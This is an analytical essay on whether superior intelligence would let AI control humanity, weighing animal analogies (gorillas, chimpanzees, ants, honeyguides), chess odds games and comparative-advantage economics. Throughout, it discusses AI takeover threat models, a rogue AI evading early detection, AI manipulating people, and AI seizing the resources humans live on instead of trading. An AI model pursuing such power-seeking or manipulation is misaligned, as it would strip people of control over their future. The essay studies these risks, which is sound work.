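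Alpöge did not release a paper explaining the proof. He first said that it would run to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary prose, then said that he had been joking and the real figure was 60,000 (Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). At ten pages a day, reading it would take more than sixteen years. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand such a document. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede see this as the loss of something essential. Mathematicians have valued proofs because anyone with the training could in principle go through one and see that it works, without trusting anybody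 else.

Mathematicians therefore know that the theorem is true but do not yet know why. A chimpanzee cannot know that any result in human science is true, or why it is, so even here the comparison overstates the gap. People wrote the statement of the theorem, built the checkers and know why the checkers are reliable.

The missing explanation is also poor evidence that humans can't understand the proof. Alpöge didn't try to keep it short and expects most of its length to turn out to be unnecessary. Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, reports that mathematicians have so far seen no sign of a new type of mathematics in the proof, and he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search through chess moves. If he is right, Claude searched further than people had through familiar kinds of ideas, which fits "more of the same ability" better than "a threshold crossed". On December 1, eleven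 days after the release, hundreds of mathematicians attended Jack Thorne's lecture on the proof in Cambridge (Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

Mathematics had proofs too large for one reader before AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages written over decades and is more than any individual can fully absorb. He says it may take a whole community to interpret what an AI produces, which he doesn't necessarily see as a fault. The comparison is imperfect because people wrote every part of the classification, so at least one person understood each part when it was new, while an AI could produce a proof without anyone having understood any of it.

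Nguyen was replying to 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published on September 11 in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major open problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to bring understanding, because nobody could do it without new insight. Mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the proof until it could go into a textbook. The medallists worry that answers will arrive so fast that people stop doing this work. They do not say that AI's ideas are too deep for people.

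Their worry makes the objection from finite speed and lifespan a practical problem. In October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open questions at once, and a limited number of specialists must do the slow work of explaining each one. Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand any one of these proofs, they may not have time to understand them all, and may come to rely on many results that nobody has explained.

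## Does greater intelligence bring control? Gorillas and chimpanzees

People who can't follow an AI's proofs can still decide what it works on and whether it runs. Anyone who says that people would lose this power too has to assume that control goes to the more intelligent side, and the usual evidence is gorillas. An adult male gorilla is several times stronger than a man, yet the survival of his species depends on what people do with its forests. Mountain gorillas numbered only a few hundred in the 1980s and now number more than a thousand, largely because people chose to pay for rangers and vets, a choice in which the gorillas had no say. In the passage where he names the gorilla problem, quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell supposes that gorillas would give a very negative opinion of their situation if they could tell us.

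### The premises of the second-species argument

Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives people power over the world and other species. Because people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, he argues, they face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things far more powerful than themselves. He then proposes a way of building AI that might solve this problem.

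The step from "more intelligent" to "more powerful" is easy to miss because Russell's definitions nearly guarantee it. He counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. A machine whose actions could be expected to achieve its objectives even against opposition would therefore be powerful by definition. But then nobody could tell how intelligent it was from its results in mathematics. They would have to see whether it got its way when people resisted. The argument that greater intelligence brings power is informative only if intelligence can be recognised before such a conflict.

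Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities, including planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and explicitly leaves out the broader idea of achieving objectives. He says one mind can still be more intelligent overall, just as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack although houses differ in many ways. Russell writes that chimpanzees may have better short-term memory than people, but that this is little consolation to a species that survives only because people allow it.

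The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave the second-species argument its name and added premises about what the AI would want. The full argument then looks like this:

1. People decide the future of other species.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent.
3. People will build AI that is much more intelligent than they are.
4. Some of this AI will act on its own in pursuit of large-scale goals that conflict with human ones.
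5. Greater intelligence would do for that AI what it did for people, so people would lose control of their future.

Ngo is most confident that people will build such AI. He is less confident that it would gain control if it were autonomous and had goals that conflicted with ours, and least confident that it would be an autonomous agent with large-scale goals. He notes that humans succeeded because they had a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. A highly intelligent AI without such a drive might not take control of anything.

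Carlsmith makes the comparison with chimpanzees. He argues that humans control their fate without being stronger than they are, so chimpanzees would have been wise to think twice before creating humans. He treats this only as suggestive, and bases his estimate of the danger on the argument, which Hawking also used, that almost any goal gives a capable planner reasons to seek power. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

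He questions how much control people have over other species. People have spent centuries trying to get rid of rats, which are no more intelligent than gorillas, yet large cities still have them. Gorillas are vulnerable to people partly because they are large, breed slowly and need forests that people can cut down. If AI threatened people the way people threaten gorillas, it would matter whether people were as easy to displace as gorillas or as hard to displace as rats.

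### Animals that outthink others without ruling them

Testing whether intelligence brings control in general requires comparing species other than humans. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares chimpanzees with leopards and lions. Chimpanzees live alongside these cats and are presumably more intelligent, but the cats sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees have not reshaped the forest to keep themselves safe. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are also much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts adds that elephants have not dominated moths.

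Some of these counterexamples are stronger than others. Elephants and moths want few of the same things, so their coexistence doesn't show which would prevail in a conflict. Leopards eat chimpanzees, so chimpanzees have a strong reason to want them gone. If greater intelligence normally brought control, we would expect chimpanzees to control leopards, but they don't.

A defender can answer that intelligence decides such contests only above a certain level. One reply to the LessWrong post puts that level at the ability to make weapons better than other animals' natural ones, and another at the ability to organise groups too large for everyone to know everyone else. Below that level, teeth and speed matter more than intelligence. This fits what we know about animals, but it weakens the argument about AI, because the evidence is then a single species crossing a single threshold, which people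 have already passed. The post concludes that a similar divide between people and AI is possible but that nobody has given a good reason to be confident of one.

Human prehistory also fits the premise poorly. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. One of the post's readers quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence.

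Chapman underrates early humans. Long before anyone farmed, people cooked with fire, settled Australia and the Americas, and probably helped wipe out many of the large animals they found there. But he is right that power and brains did not grow together. People 30,000 years ago had roughly the same brains as people today, so something else must explain the enormous growth in human power since then.

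### Cumulative culture

The leading explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that build up over generations because each learns from the last. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, makes the case for it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), arguing that people on their own are not especially good at surviving. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern that was a staple food of the local Yandruwandha people, but didn't know how to prepare it safely, and both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they had not grown up learning from people who knew the place.

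A group can also lose knowledge without becoming less intelligent. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows. They relearned these skills about forty years later, when other Inuit reached them.

Henrich does give the brain a part in this history. Once people had learned to cook and grind their food, they could manage with smaller guts and support larger brains. Larger brains made them better at learning from one another, which made culture more valuable. On this account intelligence and culture grew together, so it is hard to credit human power to one rather than the other.

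Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested how young children's abilities differ from those of apes. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should outperform apes at everything. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, children too young for school should outperform apes on social tasks but not on tasks with objects. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Each subject spent three to five hours on them over several days.

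Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or pulling in a reward with a stick. Others were social. In one, the subject watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then had to solve it too. In another, a person tried and failed to do something, and the subject had to work out what the person had meant to do. The average shares of correct responses were:

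| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical world, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social world, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and reading intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

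The chimpanzees did as well as the children on tasks involving objects and far better with the stick, which 74% of them used successfully, compared with 23% of the children. The children's largest lead was in learning from a demonstration, the skill most important to cumulative culture.

The average scores need some qualification. Children did better than both ape species on the three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the special human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Subjects could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing tends to make groups look more alike. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage, although the apes had grown up around human carers and seemed bolder in the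 test room than the children.

The age difference is a more serious problem for anyone who uses the study to argue that intelligence matters little. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children were two and a half. Toddlers who already match much older chimpanzees on tasks with objects may surpass them as they grow, and the experiment cannot show how much of that improvement would come from culture and how much from brain growth.

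Even if the cultural explanation is entirely right, intelligence is still part of why people control other species. Learning from a demonstration and reading intentions are mental abilities, and Carlsmith's cluster includes learning, communicating and cooperating. The explanation does change which abilities the second-species argument depends on. People would control other species because they learn from one another well enough for knowledge to accumulate, and the question about AI would be whether it could do this better than people.

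One reader of the LessWrong post thinks this settles the matter in our favour, because accumulating knowledge is a one-time step of the kind Vinding described, and the only remaining difference is speed. But a difference in speed may be enough to bring control. The societies that European empires conquered in the nineteenth century had been accumulating knowledge for as long as Europe had, yet they lost many of the wars to opponents who were a few generations ahead in guns and ships.

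### People with tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that human power comes from tools, not raw intelligence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that superintelligence stops being coherent as an idea once one separates capability from power. They compare AI to electricity. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they object to both utopians and doomsayers for treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

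Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, use a dispute about forecasting to argue that it is a mistake to compare an AI with an unaided person. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for skill in forecasting contests, so there was no reason to think they were near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that a savanna dweller brought to the present could not predict an election at all. People today can do it because they have polls, statistics and training. Better AI will give them better tools, so progress in AI can improve human forecasts as well as the AI's own.

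Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. Organisations have to change how they work before they can use it, and laws may have to change too. An AI that redesigned itself to be more capable would still face the same limits. They thought there were relatively few real tasks in which AI could leave people as far behind as it has in chess. Research mathematics has since become one of those tasks, but an AI can prove a theorem without anyone's permission, and their point about outside limits applies better to running a hospital or an army.

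This is a good objection to anyone who pictures a lone human facing a machine, but it is weaker against the second-species argument because it counts AI among people's tools. A tool adds to its owner's power only while it does what the owner wants. If an AI has become the opponent, people can count on their older tools and on whichever other AIs remain reliable, but not on that one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that controlling AI does not look especially hard, even if its goals are wrong. They would monitor and audit it, give each system only the permissions it needs, and build in fail-safes. They disagree with Russell and Ngo mainly about whether such measures would hold against a superhuman AI, which facts about gorillas can't settle.

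Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, criticizes the kind of definition that Russell uses. Someone argued to him that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. If intelligence is instead the ability to handle abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel thinks that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many others to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outwit the world.

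Patel's argument makes a sudden coup by one clever system less likely, but a society of automated firms could still leave people with little control. That would be closer to what happened to the gorillas than a takeover by a scheming machine would be. Farmers, loggers and hunters took over the forest, each for ordinary reasons, and most of them never thought about what gorillas might do in response.

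### What AI inherits from people

Early humans had to build their culture from almost nothing, whereas AI gets most of human culture in training, from text that people have written. A reader of the LessWrong post calls this a "culture overhang" and points out that someone in 1950 with today's code and computers could not have achieved much, because there was no internet to train on. Russell expects every general-purpose AI, whatever its body, to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race. If culture explains human dominance, AI would start with that advantage.

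A superhuman AI would also have ways of passing on knowledge that people lack. Training a human expert takes twenty or thirty years and has to start over with each person, while a developer can copy a trained model in minutes. Carlsmith notes that artificial systems can exchange information much more easily than brains can. Ngo expects copying, and AIs learning from other AIs, to matter a great deal on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence. A reader replying to Patel's essay imagines thousands of copies of one AI that combines a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Such a group would not need a leader skilled at holding it together. Carlsmith also notes that companies are more capable than individuals in some ways but still depend on human abilities and values at every level; a company made up of AIs would not.

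These advantages have limits. Much practical skill is never written down, and a model does not acquire legal authority or a good reputation by reading about them. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so they may all make the same mistake. And people keep their own culture when an AI learns it. Gorillas cannot learn from human writing, but mathematicians learned from the AI proof about matrix multiplication within weeks and extended it. People lose that benefit only if the AI withholds its discoveries or makes them faster than anyone can absorb them.

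The argument should therefore rest on the specific abilities that bring control, not on intelligence in general. AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but doesn't control people. Ngo avoids this problem by saying that AI will surpass people at the kinds of task they use to maintain and exert control, such as coordinating large societies and deploying technology. Even then, he thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent and constrained it is, and how well people cooperate. These conditions matter because people would start with nearly all the land, power stations and weapons, while the AI would start with none.

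### Chess with pieces missing

Chess players have long measured how far skill makes up for having fewer pieces by giving odds, which means that the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023), an amateur rated about 1,100 played odds games against the program Stockfish. By the rating formula, his chance of winning on equal terms was about one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. He avoided wild positions and exchanged pieces whenever he could. With the usual piece values, he began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave him with 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and he would face fewer traps. When Stockfish started without a rook instead, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win.

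He concluded that enough resources can beat any amount of intelligence, and that people might defeat a rogue AI if they found it early. But Stockfish was a poor test, because it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply well, and against good replies a program that is a queen down has no good moves. Programmers have since built versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, for playing with pieces missing. These versions keep the position complicated and avoid even exchanges, and they do far better.

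Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, played 16 fast games against a version of the chess program Leela that gave him an extra knight. He won one, drew two and lost 13. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* says this was much better than other top-50 players had managed. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela programs, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura later tried an extra rook, expecting the larger handicap to make more of a difference, and lost 9.5 to 4.5. Kaufman has published further results in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) covers an earlier match.

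| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15 out of 18 |
| A knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14 out of 16 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 out of 59 |
| A rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move (Leela moved at blitz speed) | 22 out of 31 |
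| Its queen (opponent without one knight) | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, though several other grandmasters tried. The amateur was right that a large enough material advantage can beat a superhuman player, but he was badly wrong about how large it has to be. People could easily make the same mistake with AI. When they see a capable system fail in a weak position, they learn only how that system behaves there, and a system designed for weak positions may do much better.

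Extra thinking time helps the weaker side. Kaufman estimates that top players who started a rook ahead did as well in fast games as players rated about 600 points lower did in slow ones. Under the standard rating formula, someone rated 600 points below an opponent should expect to score only about 3% of the available points, so the extra time makes a large difference. But it did not prevent losses. In Jerusalem, Leela was playing up to 12 opponents at once on a home computer, yet nobody who started a rook ahead won a game with an accuracy below 97%, as judged by Stockfish, and some players with an accuracy above 90% lost.

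The amateur listed several ways in which a real conflict would differ from chess. The world contains hidden information, new inventions and people who change sides, all of which favour the more intelligent party. But the AI could be behind by far more than a queen, because if it were discovered early it would face the world's armies while still relying on people for electricity. Unlike chess players, who can't hand their pieces to an opponent, people might also give away their initial advantage, because a company that finds its AI useful has a reason to give it more money and computers and let it make more decisions.

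Chess also makes every gain for one side a loss for the other. Another reader of the LessWrong post contrasts chess with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who has visibly committed to going straight will beat a more intelligent opponent, whose best reply is to swerve. Stags often settle a contest over mates without a fight, because a serious injury would be bad for both. Weaker parties can therefore sometimes resist a stronger side by making a conflict damaging to it, even when they would lose. They may do better still if they have something the stronger side wants and would rather buy than take.

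## Communication and trade: why people do not trade with ants

Some people hope that a superhuman AI would find it easier to buy what it wanted from people than to take it. The usual reply is that we don't trade with ants. This reply assumes that the gap in power explains why we don't: ants have nothing we want, and if they did, we could take it.

Two parties can each have something to offer and still be unable to trade. Suppose a householder wants a colony of ants to clean her kitchen floor every night in return for sugar. She needs a way to tell them which task she wants done. The ants need to recognise the sugar as payment, not just as food they have found, and they need enough memory to connect it with work they did hours earlier. Each side also has to be able to keep the bargain even after the other has done its part.

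Communication bandwidth is how much two parties can convey to each other. A growl is near the low end because it conveys only a warning, while a contract with dates, conditions and penalties is near the high end. Many useful exchanges need very little bandwidth. For example, a householder and an ant colony would both gain if she could convey a single offer of honey in the garden if the ants leave the kitchen.

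### A million ants for five dollars a day

Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the usual explanation is wrong. She lists many jobs that ants could do for people, such as clearing deposits from pipes, cleaning the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue into cracks, checking inside walls for smoke and keeping other insects off crops. People can't get these services by overpowering a colony, which would give them only some dirt and a few crumbs.

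Paying the ants would be cheap. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms, which costs roughly $3 if they accept sugar. Grace raises this to $5 because foraging ants collect more than they eat. She bases her estimate of their work on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so a colony could clear them for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States. These are guesses, and a cafeteria might not want ants near its food, but even if the ants cost seven times as much, a day of their work would cost no more than an hour of a cleaner's.

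Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. AI can already talk to people, so that barrier would not exist between people and AI. For an AI to be in the position people are in with ants, it would have to want many tasks done that people do better than it does and be willing to pay well for them, but be unable to tell people so or even warn them to get out of the way.

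In Hawking's analogy, the dam builder floods the anthill partly because nobody can tell the ants to move. Builders can tell people to leave a valley, and in the twentieth century governments moved tens of millions of people to make way for reservoirs. Many received poor compensation or none, so being able to talk did not get them a good bargain, but it let them leave instead of drowning. They also had somewhere else to go, so a warning would be of little use if an AI wanted all the land on the planet.

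One item on Grace's list complicates her explanation, because farmers have used ants against crop pests since about the year 400 without communicating with them. The ants eat the insects they find, which happens to be what the farmers want. Ants have a similar arrangement with aphids, which they protect from predators in return for a sugary liquid called honeydew. Two species don't need to communicate when their habits already fit together, but without communication the stronger side can use only what the weaker side already does.

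### Animals that do exchange with people

If Grace is right, people should be willing to trade with much less intelligent creatures wherever the two can communicate. At the Uluwatu Temple in Bali, people trade with long-tailed macaques, which steal glasses, shoes and phones from visitors and return them for food. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021) filmed these exchanges on 273 days in 2015 and 2016 for *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*. After a theft, the monkey steps aside and waits for one of the temple staff to offer an egg, a cracker or a bag of fruit. Adult monkeys succeeded in 69% of their attempts to steal and 92% of their attempts to barter, compared with 39% and 72% for juveniles.

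The adult monkeys had learned which objects people value. Temple staff tried to buy back 99% of stolen electronic devices and wallets, but only 8% of empty containers such as camera bags. When researchers offered a more valuable and a less valuable object, adults took the more valuable one in 70 of 80 trials, while juveniles showed no clear preference. Adults also waited for more food when they held something valuable. The monkeys and the staff were in effect haggling, though they shared hardly any signals.

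The monkeys' bartering is closer to ransom than to trade, because each exchange begins with a theft. The monkeys can demand something in return because they hold an item that its owner wants back undamaged. The staff could probably end the thefts by trapping or killing the monkeys. Their unwillingness to do so, which the gains from bartering don't explain, protects the monkeys.

Capuchin monkeys have learned to buy food with tokens. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, begin with Adam Smith's remark that "nobody ever saw a dog make a fair and deliberate exchange" of bones with another dog. They gave six capuchins aluminium discs to spend, one at a time, with either of two experimenters offering different foods. When the experimenters changed the prices or the number of discs, the monkeys adjusted their purchases much as a sensible shopper would.

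People designed the capuchins' market and taught them to use it, and the capuchins understood only part of it. According to *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, which tested five capuchins, the animals treat tokens as symbols for food but not yet as money. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* mentions experiments in which monkeys failed to plan their use of tokens to get more food later. Animals with this limitation can trade on the spot but could not agree to deliver something next month.

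The greater honeyguide, a wild African bird that eats wax, leads people to bees' nests in exchange for food, without any training. It knows where bees nest but can't easily get at the wax, so it calls to a person and flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The person smokes out the bees, chops the nest open and takes the honey, and the bird can eat the wax that remains.

Yao honey hunters in Mozambique use a loud trill followed by a grunt to ask honeyguides to lead them to bees' nests. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds understand the call by playing recordings of it on some honey-hunting trips and other sounds on the rest. The other sounds were words the hunters called out and the calls of a different bird (University of Cambridge, *How honeyguide birds talk to people*, 2016). The Yao call raised the chance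 that a honeyguide would guide the party from 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest from 17% to 54%.

The call is a local convention. Hadza hunters in Tanzania whistle instead, and the birds there were over three times as likely to cooperate with someone who whistled as with someone who gave the Yao call. In Mozambique, the birds were almost twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the whistle. The University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds* compares the calls to words in different languages, which are arbitrary sounds with agreed meanings.

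Honeyguides help people find bees' nests more reliably than people reward them for it. In *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions*, Wood, Pontzer and colleagues (2014) found that the birds increased the rate at which the Hadza found nests by 560% and helped supply 8–10% of their diet. Instead of rewarding the birds, the Hadza hid, buried or burned the honeycomb to keep them hungry so that they would guide again.

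Yao hunters leave wax for honeyguides, partly because they believe that a bird left without it will lead people to fewer nests and to dangerous animals. Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, looked for evidence of such punishment. In 2018 honeyguides led people to something other than bees in 4 of 108 hunts, three times to a snake and once to a dead mammal. This did not happen more often after people had failed to provide wax, and the researchers think the birds had probably misremembered a location. Four cases are too few to rule out punishment, but there is no good evidence that honeyguides can make people reward them. Even though the birds have a valuable service and a way to offer it, people decide what the birds get in return.

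People may also become better at communicating with animals. Julie Elie, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, has helped identify about 11 types of call in zebra finches. The birds confuse calls with similar meanings more often than calls that merely sound alike, which suggests that they understand what the calls mean. *AI could help humans "talk" to birds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the hope that AI will recognise such calls and produce others that the birds understand, though nobody has yet held a two-way conversation this way. How much two sides can communicate therefore depends partly on the abilities of the stronger side, and Grace suggests that an AI might work out how to talk even to ants.

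### Would being able to talk be enough?

Grace's critics suspect that ants lack more than language. To clean a floor on request, a colony would have to know which floor its employer meant, notice when it had finished and adapt if someone moved the furniture. Ants may be physically able to do most of the jobs on Grace's list but mentally unable to do them on purpose. Grace acknowledges that ants may lack the necessary concepts as well as words, and may not have the memory and stable identity to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier.

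If so, low intelligence is part of the barrier, but it may not prevent people from trading with a superhuman AI. Most of the jobs probably need no more understanding than a dog has, and people understand offers, deadlines and penalties. Some of an AI's concepts may be beyond human understanding, but it wouldn't need those to ask people to mine copper or stay away from a cable. It might need them to explain a complicated contract, and then people would have to sign without fully understanding it. A shared language would also let an AI manipulate people, which might cost it less than paying them.

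People may also be less reliable partners than the argument assumes. If an AI told the inhabitants of a city to leave or die, some would be insulted enough to devote themselves to sabotage, even with no hope of winning. A householder who expected one ant in a hundred to chew through her wiring out of resentment would probably poison the ants rather than offer them honey. However, people have courts and police to hold each other to agreements, and a buyer can offer a lower price to allow for some breaches. Offers that leave people better off would also provoke much less sabotage than threats.

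The AI's reliability matters at least as much. Someone who gives up her land today in return for food next year needs a reason to think the AI will still deliver the food once it has the land.

A more serious problem is that people may have little to sell to AI. Grace accepts that ants can do many things that people cannot, while AI may eventually do everything that people can. But she argues that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and that people might remain useful for a range of niche tasks for some time. Her critics answer that an AI could build machines to do any human job with fewer resources, just as a person who could talk to ants might still prefer to breed ants that ate less. For example, machines would not pay people to pedal generators, even if everyone pedalled reliably, because there are much more efficient ways to make electricity.

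### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard answer to the worry that people would have nothing to sell. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The gain depends on comparative advantage, which belongs to the producer who gives up least of other goods to make a given good. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour making either of two goods, A and B:

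| Producer | A made in an hour | B made in an hour | Cost of one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 A |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 A |

In the hour the AI spends making 100 B, it could have made 100 A, so it gives up one A for each B. The person gives up only half an A for each B, so she has the comparative advantage in B even though she makes it fifty times more slowly than the AI does.

Now suppose she spends an hour making 2 B and trades them to the AI for 1.5 A. Working alone, she would have made 1 A in that hour, so she gains 0.5 A. The AI would have had to give up 2 A to make 2 B itself, but it gives her only 1.5 A, so it also gains 0.5 A. Both sides gain at any price between half an A and one A for each B. The size of the AI's lead makes no difference. If it could make a million A or a million B in an hour, it would still give up one A for each B it made, so the same trade would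 still benefit both.

However, this calculation assumes that the person will be there whether or not the AI trades with her. She needs food, space and energy, and the AI could use the same resources for something else. Suppose that the resources she needs for each hour of life would let the AI make 3 A. Its options for that hour are then:

| What the AI does | What it gains |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0 |
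| Buys 2 B from her for 1.5 A | 0.5 A |
| Forces her to make 2 B and pays nothing | 2 A |
| Takes the resources she lives on | 3 A |

Taking the resources brings the AI six times as much as trading. A lower price would not change its choice, because the person won't sell 2 B for less than the 1 A she could make alone. The AI therefore can't gain more than 1 A from the trade. Even forced labour is worth less to it than the resources. This doesn't contradict Ricardo, who compared trading with not trading rather than with robbery.

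The AI's lead made no difference to the trade, but it matters a great deal here, because the more an AI can make with a given amount of land or energy, the more it loses by leaving that land or energy to someone else. Ricardo also treated each country's supply of labour as fixed. An AI that can copy itself can work as many hours as its chips and electricity allow, so it has little reason to buy human labour to save its own time. It would be short of energy and materials, which people also use.

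Trade also takes time and resources. A parent making dinner might not hand the job to a toddler, even if the toddler worked for free, because the trouble of watching the toddler and replacing spoiled food would outweigh the value of the help.

### Horses and $77 of sunlight

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, have argued that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines superintelligences that surround the Sun with collectors to catch all its energy. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up that share of the energy. The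 same share of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77.

Arnault could easily spare $77, but his wealth is no reason to expect him to send it to any particular person who asks. An AI that cared about people would want to spare the sunlight, but the accelerationists' argument was supposed to work without assuming that the AI cares.

People might hope to trade for the sunlight instead. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault would have to want a cookie, value it at more than $77 and be unable to get one for less. Yudkowsky illustrates Ricardo's law of comparative advantage with two countries that save labour by specialising in hot dogs or buns. He points out that the law never guaranteed that horses would not be sent to glue factories once cars arrived, because a horse's work may be worth less than the hay it eats, or that Europeans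 would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. To trade for their sunlight, people would have to use it to produce more of what superintelligences value than superintelligences could produce with it themselves, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to fewer than 5 million around 1960. Owners sent some to slaughter and bred fewer to replace the rest. There are now more than 6 million, mostly because people enjoy riding and racing them. The recovery shows that a species can survive losing its economic role if the stronger side likes having it around, but it doesn't support the hope that people could live by selling their labour.

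Horses also differ from people in that they never traded with anyone. They belonged to their owners and could not refuse to work. A later defence of Yudkowsky's point rests on this difference. Ricardo's theory assumes that each side owns itself and can refuse to trade, so a country that dislikes the price can still make its own cloth and wine. If the ruler of England conquered Portugal, he would still have a reason to give the Portuguese the work in which they had a comparative advantage, but he would decide whether they got anything for it. On this view, Ricardo's theory never applied to horses, so they are not a counterexample to it. Anyone who uses the theory to reassure people about AI has to show that it would apply to people.

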